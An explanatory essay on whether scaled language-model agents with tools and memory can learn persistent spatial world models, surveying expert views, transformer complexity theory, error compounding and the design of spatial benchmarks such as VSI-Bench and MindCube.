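# Can Scaled Language Models with Tools and Memory Learn Lasting Maps of the World? How to Test for a Ceiling

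## The dispute and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from the tokens before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and developers now connect such models to web browsers, code editors, cameras and robots. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained this way can learn where things are, keep track of them once they are out of sight, and work out what an action will change. The evidence is mixed. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that one such network gave near-perfect driving directions in New York, but the map implied by its answers was full of nonexistent streets. Another network was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet a simple classifier could identify the position on the board from the network's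 internal activity with 99.5% accuracy, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025).

Both were research models with one narrow task each, so neither result settles much about the large systems of 2026. But the results do show why experts can expect opposite things from the same technology.

### From next-token prediction to agents

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software cuts a text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The transformer passes these lists through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of internal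 weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. To produce text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again. A multimodal model also takes images or video. An encoder turns patches of each picture into lists of numbers that the network can process alongside the words.

"Next-token prediction" names a task without specifying what a network has to compute to do it well, and much of the dispute is about what that computation is.

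Developers then train the model further. Preference training adjusts it towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgement rates highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems, and strengthens the behaviour that led to success. After that, the developers normally freeze the weights. A deployed model that spends a week exploring a building ends with the same weights it started with, so anything it has learned about the building must be stored outside them.

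The nearest place is the context window, which holds the text and images the model can take into account at once. An agent loop fills that window. This program repeatedly shows the model what has happened, lets it choose an action, carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Some actions are tool calls, where the model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or a short Python script, and the surrounding software runs it. All of that software is called the harness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the harness determines how the model gets its context, how it connects to the world and what actions it can take.

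The harness also determines what happens when the context window fills up. It can drop old observations, move them to a file, or replace them with a summary (compaction). If an agent forgets where a door was, the model may be weak, or the harness may have removed the observation that showed the door.

### World models and spatial beliefs

The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Its technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains it using a loop formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a state, which consists of every object, position, velocity and property at a given moment. The agent sees only observations, such as the pixels in a video frame, and uses them to choose an action.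 The action changes the state, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats.

A world model represents the state of the world and how actions change it, and can be used for prediction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a sharp critic of language models, gave much the same definition in an April 2026 lecture. In his definition, a world model predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and an imagined action a, which can be written as P(s′ | s, a). An agent with a good world model can compare the predicted results of several actions before it acts.

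Since the state is hidden, the agent also needs an estimate of it:

B(S) ≈ P(S | history)

Here S is the state, the history is every observation and action so far, and B is the agent's belief, a probability for each way the world might be. The sign is ≈ because no practical agent computes the right-hand side exactly. In theory the belief changes at each step by a fixed rule. After action a and observation o,

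B′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) B(s)

The sum moves the old belief forward through the world model, and the factor in front corrects it against what the agent now sees.

A key is in one of three rooms, A, B or C, and an agent has no clue which, so it gives each room a probability of one third. It looks into A and sees no key, but it misses a key that is there one time in ten. The probability for A therefore drops to about 5%, and B and C rise to about 48% each. The agent then carries everything in B over to C without looking at what it is carrying. It should now give C about 95% and B zero. If it still answers "B or C, even odds", it has remembered what it saw but failed to work out the effect of its own action.

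A spatial belief is a belief of this kind about the layout of a place, including the parts the agent cannot see. It can be egocentric, described from the agent's own position ("the door is behind me"), or allocentric, described in a frame fixed to the place ("the door is in the north wall"). A cognitive map sets out the belief as positions and directions in one shared frame, and experimenters often ask a model to write one down. The formula does not specify how the agent stores any of this, so it could use a table in a file or a pattern of activity across thousands of artificial neurons.

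That freedom makes the question "does it have a world model?" ambiguous. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell describes a scale proposed by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, which ranks models of the solar system by the questions they can answer. A look-up table holds stored answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can answer counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thought in early 2025 that language models had produced some things like maps, and something like an orrery when tracking who does what in a story, but that there was little evidence of detailed causal simulation.

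### Renderers, simulators and planners

Companies now use "world model" for products that do different jobs. In June 2026, World Labs, which the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, proposed sorting these products by which part of the loop they output.

A renderer outputs observations as pixels for people to view. Video generators are renderers, and so is Google's Genie 3, which generates an interactive scene as the user moves through it. Renderers are judged by whether the picture looks right. World Labs points out that the buildings in a generated drone shot may be flawless from above but incoherent when someone tries to drive between them.

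A simulator outputs states, which consist of geometry that stays consistent when inspected and physics that an architect or a robot's training program can compute with. World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three, because a scene's geometry and dynamics determine both how it looks and what happens when someone acts in it. The company also sells a simulator, Marble, which generates 3D environments together with collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine needs to detect when objects touch.

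A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs the actions to take next. World Labs mainly has robots in mind, and it acknowledges that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations so far have involved short tasks in tightly constrained laboratory setups.

Under this scheme, a language model in an agent loop is a planner. When asked to write out a map, it must also act as a small-scale simulator and produce a state. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other, like the New York model that gave good directions but had an inaccurate map. World Labs expects all three functions to merge in one model eventually, because drawing a cup, predicting how it will respond to a push and planning how to grasp it require largely the same knowledge.

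### What "spatial", "persistent" and "continuous" add

A model of chess openings or of a customer database is a kind of world model. The term "spatial" limits the discussion to positions, distances, directions and the routes between places. These facts constrain each other tightly. For example, if the kitchen is north of the hall and the hall is north of the porch, we can infer without looking that the porch is not north of the kitchen.

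"Persistent" means that the belief survives, correctly updated, after the thing has gone out of view or out of the context window. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a failure of persistence in a generated video. A dog runs behind a love seat and its collar disappears, and when the camera pans back, the love seat has become a sofa. Each frame looks plausible, but nothing keeps the furniture consistent between frames. Persistence also requires updating what is stored, since a perfect recording of the three rooms would still leave the key in the wrong place.

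"Continuous" has two meanings that people often conflate. It can mean that real space and motion vary by degrees, so an agent has to handle a turn of 37° as well as squares on a board. It can also mean that real observations arrive in a stream that does not pause while the agent thinks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* that a million tokens would hold only about 20 minutes of naively recorded live video. At that rate, a month of video takes more than two billion tokens, so an agent has to choose what to keep. Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after deployment, is a separate idea. It is one possible way to build a lasting map, and a good set of notes might be another.

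### The case that scaling will fall short

Most of the loudest advocates on either side run companies that depend on the answer. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. Li's World Labs raised a similar sum and announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights*. The firms betting on language models have far more at stake.

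LeCun objects to what the network learns to predict. Much of the raw detail in a video, like the exact flutter of a curtain, is unpredictable and does not matter. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract state that leaves out the unimportant detail, and makes its predictions in that abstract form. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that a robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun also argues from the amount of experience involved. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He also argues that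 small errors accumulate over a long output.

At Brown he said that almost none of today's agent systems can predict the outcome of their actions. That claim is about current products and can be tested. His claim that the whole approach is a dead end is much stronger and does not follow from the first. A transformer that predicts tokens at its output may still form abstract states in its inner layers, as the small Othello network did. His timetable is cautious. He said that, at best, the field might be convinced within five years that it is on a good path to human-level intelligence.

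Li's reason is that language models learn the statistical structure of text, and people never write down most of the geometry, forces and light that shape the physical world. This argument concerns training data and outputs, and is milder than LeCun's. The World Labs essay says that language models have an extraordinary command of concepts and reasoning, and it does not rule out that a multimodal transformer could learn space from the right data. But it warns that such data is scarce, since 3D scenes with explicit geometry and physical annotations are orders of magnitude rarer than internet video.

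The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack world models, which he defined in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025) as persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of some set of entities. Video games and chess programs have them. In a language model, he argues, nobody can point to the place where it keeps what it knows about a given person, or to the procedure that revises it. His main example was chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight and then make that very move in a game, and OpenAI's o3 made illegal moves within a few turns. These examples come from 2025 models and are now dated. Language models have no explicit table of entities by design, but the conclusion that they therefore cannot track entities reliably is an empirical claim, which results from newer models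 can refute. Marcus told Marketplace (2025) that he wants people to program some of the rules of the world in by hand.

Mitchell is the most reserved of the four. She concluded in February 2025 that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models did not yet exist, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can never have one. She worries that these networks run on "bags of heuristics", huge collections of local rules that nearly always give the right answer but break in unfamiliar conditions. The New York model fits that description, because its performance plummeted when the researchers closed some streets and added detours. She also speculates that humans may form compact models of the world because our memory and energy are limited. A network with room for millions of special rules has less need to find the general one, which is a reason to doubt that size alone will be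 enough.

### The case that scaling will suffice, or nearly

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument on the other side, which Mitchell quotes at length. He said that text is a projection of the world, so a network that keeps getting better at predicting text has to recover more of that world. Brockman argued similarly in April 2026 that deep learning finds the rules that generated the data and can then apply them in new contexts. He considered the debate over how far text models can go definitively answered, and said that they will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point where a system matches the full range of human abilities. By then OpenAI had stopped offering video generation to concentrate its computing power on the GPT line, though it continued video-generation research for robotics.

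Even the people who built these systems differ in how confident they are. According to Transformer, Sutskever has since said that the age of scaling is giving way to another age of research. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offers the most developed version. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps producing gains as all of these grow. Reinforcement learning, he said, now shows the same steady gains that pre-training did. Patel raised an objection, which he loosely attributed to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement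 learning, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no human sees trillions of words, but guessed that this probably does not matter. He sees training as somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and says a trained model learns quickly from whatever is in its context window. He thinks training and learning in context together "may just be enough", and he regards longer windows as an engineering problem. When Patel pointed out that users see quality drop when the context gets very long, Amodei answered that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones.

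The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Amodei's target is what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and his examples are mostly code, science and office work. A system might reach that target and still be poor at remembering the layout of a warehouse, and a model that keeps an excellent map of the warehouse could still fall well short of general intelligence. Success at software is evidence that scaling works, but only indirect evidence about spatial belief.

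Hassabis stands between the two camps but closer to the scalers. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that if pushed he would say AGI needs one or two more big innovations. He rejected LeCun's "dead end" claim. For him, the only open question was whether large foundation models will be a key component of the final system or the whole of it. In the Y Combinator interview he put the odds that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50-50. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency as unsolved problems. A lasting map would involve all four, so his estimate for AGI does not imply confidence about maps.

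Angjoo Kanazawa, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, told Scientific American that a language model in a way already has a very good world model, even if nobody really understands how it works. But she thinks a system that takes in a stream of observations, updates its understanding and acts accordingly is still missing, and she doubts that AGI is possible without one.

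## Four meanings of a ceiling, and what theory rules out

LeCun's "dead end" and Mitchell's doubt that size alone will be enough are different claims. In the strict sense, a ceiling is a level that an approach cannot pass however much anyone scales or equips it. In practice, people who say that language models have hit a ceiling may mean any of four things:

1. The architecture cannot compute the thing. No setting of the weights would let a transformer keep a correct map. It takes a proof to establish this, and one working example refutes it.
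2. Suitable weights exist, but training never finds them. The evidence comes from training networks on tasks with a known rule and checking whether they learn the rule or a patchwork that breaks on longer inputs.
3. Training finds them, but at a price nobody will pay. Here the evidence is how fast errors fall as data, size and written steps grow, so the answer changes as computing gets cheaper.
4. Today's systems fail. Benchmarks can show this, but only for the models and harnesses they tested.

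The four meanings are easy to confuse. A bad benchmark score does not show that a task is impossible, and a proof that some transformer could do a task does not show that any product can.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that must answer a question with its next token can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay fixed as n grows.

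The proof turns the transformer into such a circuit. The network has a fixed number of layers, say 80. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average over other positions and passes the result through a small network. If each number has on the order of log n bits, enough to name any position in the input, a circuit with majority gates can do this arithmetic in constant depth. Stacking 80 of these circuits still gives constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so more precision does not help.

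If you keep swapping five identical cups, they can end up in any of 120 orders. With two cups, you only need to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and a shallow circuit can count that. Tracking three or four cups breaks down into a few stages of this easy kind, but tracking five does not. Barrington's theorem, from the 1980s, shows that the five-cup problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to log n.

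Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

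The result also applies only to exact answers and to inputs of unlimited length. A real agent makes a finite number of updates, so it matters how many a network of a given depth can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of updates. The network combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, so every few extra layers double the number it can handle. By their estimate, 32 layers are enough for 107 updates and 80 layers for about 440,000, although their formal bound gives about half as many updates.

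They also trained transformers on shuffles of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which each stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the network's width added only about seven updates to it. *Looped Transformers* (2026), an overview of networks that run the same layers repeatedly, reports that blank tokens used as extra workspace do not lift a fixed-depth transformer out of TC⁰ either. Running the layers more times on longer inputs does lift it out of TC⁰.

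### How much of a map is this hard?

The theorem limits mapping less than it may seem to. Liu and Lee (2026) proved in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is as hard as the cup problem. But if the objects look different, the task becomes a visual search, which is easy for a shallow circuit. Most of a building is like that, because walls stay put and an agent can usually recognise a sofa when it sees it again.

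Tracking the agent's own movement is also easy in this sense, as long as the agent stays on a flat floor. It can add up its turns to get its heading at each step, then add up its displacements to get its position. Sums of this kind are in TC⁰.

Rotation in three dimensions, by contrast, contains one of the hard shuffle problems. Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, argue that a fixed-depth image encoder therefore cannot represent 3D rotation faithfully in one pass. The step from the theorem to the encoder looks weak. The encoder receives only the final image, not the list of rotations, and reading an object's orientation from a picture does not obviously require composing the rotations that produced it.

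Their experiment has a similar problem. They trained small linear models to predict how a single movement changes an image's encoding, then chained the predictions for up to 20 movements. The error for 3D rotations was about 6 to 18 times the error for sideways shifts. But the fit was already poor for a single rotation, which requires no composition (in one example, R² was 0.32, against 0.79 for a shift). The encoders represent 3D rotation badly, but the experiment does not show that limited depth is the reason.

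### Written steps and outside memory

The one-pass limit no longer applies when the model can write before it answers. The model can write down the new order of the cups after each swap, so the next pass only has to read that order and apply one more swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. For an input of length n, about log n steps add little. With a number of steps proportional to n, the model can track any system with a finite number of states, including the five cups. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

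In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the head's past movements to get its position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. An agent with a log of its travels could look up the contents of a room in much the same way.

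The proof assumes a slightly altered normalisation step and idealised attention, which splits all its weight equally among the best-matching positions. Later work has removed most of these assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and written steps can simulate any Turing machine, though its construction needs exponentially many steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this exponential growth and allows the coarse 16-bit rounding that real models use, but the network's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the computation's length.

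Their result about summaries matters more for lasting maps. If the model periodically replaces its written steps with a summary of the current state, the context window only has to be large enough for that state, however much time has passed. In principle, compaction can therefore preserve a map if the summary contains everything that matters.

They tested this on Sudoku with small transformers that learned to imitate a standard search procedure, writing a summary after every 512 tokens. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of work solved 99.96% of a test sample. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which took 1 million to 9 million tokens each. That is a long time to keep a state intact, but a Sudoku solver's state is small, exact and fully known. An agent in an unfamiliar building has none of these advantages.

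Every real context window is finite, so a model that conditions only on its window is formally a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external dictionary that could grow without bound. A simple text-matching program fetched each prompt from the dictionary and stored the model's output there. Schuurmans wrote prompts for every rule of a small universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other computer, and checked that the model gave the right output in all 29 possible cases. The model always picked its most likely token, so the same prompt would always give the same output and 29 checks were enough for a proof.

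The model's weights did not change. But the proof assumes unlimited memory and flawless execution, and the prompts took effort. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle, could not get every model to work, and never got if-then-else statements to work reliably. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), showed that ordinary token-by-token generation can also be universal, without the external memory.

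### What this leaves for agents that loop

The claim that the architecture cannot compute a map hardly applies to an agent that loops, writes and keeps files. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof explicitly excludes models that read their own earlier output, as every agent does. With enough steps and storage, some transformer in a loop can carry out any map-keeping procedure that a computer can.

The remaining limit is on the work done between two writes. If a harness feeds in a minute of video and requires an immediate answer, the one-pass bound applies to that minute. Retrieval has a similar limit. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent cannot reliably answer a question from one batch of stored frames, chosen in advance, when the first finding determines where to look next. A larger batch does not help unless it includes every stored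 frame. The agent needs another round of retrieval, which takes time, and a robot may have only a few seconds.

The theorems also assume that the input is correct. A procedure that updates a map perfectly will still produce a wrong map if it reads the wrong swap from the video.

### Whether training finds it, and what it costs

Liu and Lee's shell game shows how the four claims differ. In early 2026 they gave video models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 12-second clips with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All the models scored near chance, one in three. Liu and Lee link this to the complexity theorem, but the theorem concerns at least five objects and unlimited swaps. The models also failed with two cups, where counting swaps is enough to solve the task, and their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. When Gemini wrote out the swaps step by step, its reasoning was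 coherent but often described movements that had not happened.

So these systems failed at a task that a transformer can do. Training an open model only on final answers did not fix the problem, but training one called Molmo2 to write out the object's path before answering raised accuracy above 90%. Molmo2 could already follow objects in video, and it only needed extra training on synthetic text to learn the format.

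*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) also supports the learning claim. It found that transformers trained on shuffles learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, even though a single rule would cover them all. Merrill and Sabharwal's depth experiment is more encouraging, since ordinary training found solutions nearly as efficient as the theoretical ones. Training data seems to matter a great deal. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on final answers alone can lead a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right data. Together, these results show that more of the same data may not be enough, though they don't show that training can never find a good map-keeping procedure.

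The theory mostly shows which ways of scaling a model are needlessly expensive. A model that relies on width to track longer shuffles in one pass needs its width to grow exponentially, whereas a few more layers or a written note per update would be enough. But writing a note per update also becomes expensive if an agent makes millions of updates with a large model.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate over a long output concerns reliability. In 2023, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides let e be the probability that a token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

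P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same formula applies to a map if we replace tokens with updates. If each update is 99% reliable, the chance that the map is still intact after 200 updates is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The algebra is right, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) grants, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in the 5 to 10% of tokens where the model makes a real decision. By itself, that would slow the decay but leave it exponential.

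Repair makes a bigger difference. Suppose the agent checks each update and catches nine errors in ten before storing them. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of an intact map after 200 steps rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. But checking only delays the decline, and after 2,000 steps the chance is back to about 13%.

To escape the decay, the agent must be able to fix errors already in the map. Say a correct map goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong map gets fixed with probability r. In the long run, the map is correct a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is about 91%, and it no longer depends on the number of steps. An agent can make such a repair when it walks back into a room and notices that the door is on the other side, but not when it writes a long answer without looking at anything.

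The formula gives the chance that every update was right, so it also counts a single wrong update as failure. But one misplaced chair leaves the rest of the map usable. An error in the agent's estimate of its own heading is worse, because it shifts everything the agent maps afterwards.

Lin and colleagues ran into the compounding problem in practice when they asked seven open models, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, to keep a running state over 300 updates in synthetic walkthroughs. By their analysis, this requires an error rate below 1 in 300 per update, which none of the models achieved. Removing the running state raised their main model's average score from 35.4 to 58.0. They recommend storing the original observations and having software compute any totals from them. The models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems, but the recommendation makes sense for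 any agent that makes errors in its updates.

### Drift and continuous quantities

Position estimates go wrong gradually. Suppose an agent misjudges each step by about 0.1 m, in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps:

0.1 m × √400 = 2 m

After 400 steps the agent is typically about 2 m off, enough to put it in the wrong room. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to 40 m. A random turning error of 1° per step also produces a sideways error of roughly 40 m over 400 half-metre steps in a straight line.

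Landmarks stop this growth. If every 25 steps the agent recognises a landmark whose position it knows and corrects its own position exactly, the random error only builds up to about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 m between corrections. All of this applies equally to a wheeled robot with no language model.

Lyu and colleagues argue that written steps will not fix spatial reasoning, because approximation errors on continuous quantities grow like (1 + ε)ᴺ over N steps. That is the worst case. Rotations preserve distances, so if every approximate step is itself a proper rotation, the errors at most add up, to about N × ε. Rounding can also remove small errors before they accumulate. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, extra layers move any value close to −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number. This works for facts like "the door is open", but not for a position that could be anywhere.

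Reading and writing discrete tokens does not by itself prevent a model from representing continuous space, because the network computes on continuous vectors between input and output, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. Researchers have also worked on letting models take extra steps in this internal form before they write anything, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls latent thought. Probes can test whether trained networks actually hold spatial positions in their vectors.

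Written numbers are also precise enough. Each extra digit makes a coordinate ten times more precise. Suppose an agent writes its position to the nearest centimetre after every step. Over 400 steps, rounding adds a typical error of about 6 cm per coordinate, compared with 2 m from misjudging the steps.

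## Choosing spatial tests that cannot be passed by shortcuts

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs an 80-question test of spatial reasoning. Its *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 93.8% of the questions correctly. *PolyComp* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50% on a test about 3D shapes built from cubes. Someone could therefore cite one test to argue that models can reason about space, or the other to argue that they cannot.

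The two numbers are compatible because the tests measure different things. To judge whether a score is evidence for or against a ceiling, a reader needs to know which ability the test isolates, whether a model could answer without using the visual input, whether it has trained on the same items or close copies, and how well people do.

### One score, several abilities

"Spatial reasoning" covers at least five abilities, and models are much better at some than at others. Relations are the easiest, and nine of sixteen models in Snap's run answered every relational question correctly. Judging distances and sizes requires a sense of scale. Changing viewpoint means working out what would be on the left of someone standing elsewhere. Planning a route requires searching through possible routes as well as having a map. Mental rotation means imagining an object turned around.

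VSI-Bench mixes most of these. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it from 288 videos of real homes, offices and factories. Other researchers had already scanned these places in 3D, so software could compute most of the answers. Its roughly 5,000 questions cover eight tasks: counting objects, comparing distances, judging directions, planning a route, estimating object size, room size and absolute distance, and recalling the order in which objects appeared.

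Some tasks are multiple choice. For the numerical ones, Yang and colleagues check the answer against ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and score it by the fraction it meets. If the true distance is 5 m and the model answers 4.1 m, the answer is 18% off, meets seven of the ten tolerances and scores 0.7.

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. They scored between 94% and 100% on the tasks about layout and order, and lost most of their points on the measurement tasks. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered the full set of questions and scored about 33 points below the human average. Seven of the twelve open models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

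*ChainSpace* (2026) lists 55.0 for GPT-5 and 52.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, so general models had gained surprisingly little since the 2024 results. The changes also varied widely by task. In the task-by-task scores that *GeoRecall* (2026) reproduces, Gemini rose from 45.4 overall with version 1.5 Pro to 51.5 with 2.5 Pro. Its score for recalling the order of objects doubled, from 34.6 to 71.3, while its score for counting them fell from 56.2 to 43.8. Its score for judging directions, a skill closer to what a map is for, barely changed, from 46.3 to 47.8.

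The highest scores belong to small models with spatial training. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a system built on a model with 4 billion parameters, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for one with about 10 billion. Either the training works very well, or the models have learned shortcuts specific to the test.

### Answering without looking

A model can often guess the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. It can also exploit patterns in a test's answers. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped create VSI-Bench, found that the correct answer to more than half of that test's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, another visual test, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

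The usual check for shortcuts is to run the test without the pictures. *V-REX* (2025) did this for a test of visual exploration, and accuracy fell close to chance on most question types. The exception was navigation questions, which matter most for the dispute about maps. Their wording apparently contained enough spatial clues for models to beat chance without the pictures.

This check only finds shortcuts that a model can already use. To find the ones it could learn, Brown and colleagues split VSI-Bench's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers from four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. Training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. They compared this with MMStar, whose designers had already filtered out questions that models could answer without the images. Before training,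 the model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions in both tests. Training added 13.6 points to that score on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Ordinary training can have the same effect. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so nearly all of the apparent progress was possible without seeing the videos.

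They then removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions to make VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the same training added 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without, so shortcuts still helped considerably, though less than before. Developers can at least report scores on both versions. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes a system that sends each question to one of two specialist models. The system beat its baseline by 6.9 points on a held-out part of VSI-Bench and by a similar margin on the debiased questions, so that gain probably doesn't come from these shortcuts. A score of 73 is much harder to interpret without such a check.

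Memorised answers are a related problem. VSI-Bench has been public since December 2024, and newer models may have trained on its questions. Designers can avoid this by generating fresh questions with a program. SpatialViz-Bench has 1,180 questions made this way, covering mental rotation, folding and similar skills. People score about 82% on it, according to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page. But a developer can use the same kind of program to generate training questions, and the model may then learn patterns in the program's questions instead of the skill.

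### MindCube and SPACE

MindCube comes closer to testing a spatial belief, because its questions are about things out of view. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, wrote 21,154 questions about groups of photographs. In the Rotation setting, the camera turns on the spot. In the Around setting, it moves around objects that partly hide one another. In the Among setting, which supplies 86% of the questions, each photograph shows a central object in front of a different neighbour, and the model has to combine the photographs into one layout.

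Guessing would score about 32%. The best of the 17 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 47.6%, and GPT-5 came within a fraction of a point of that. GPT-5 scored 93% on Rotation, 42% on Around and 34% on Among. It could follow a turning camera but did little better than guessing when it had to combine views from different places.

*ChainSpace* reports 56.3% for the same version of GPT-5 and 70.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two runs of GPT-5 differ by nine points, which is a reason to compare models only within one team's table, since prompts and question subsets vary. Gemini 3 Pro's 14-point lead is more informative because it comes from a single table. After training on eight million spatial examples, a model in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) reached 85.7%, so the 47.6% that models reached in 2025 was not a ceiling in the strict sense.

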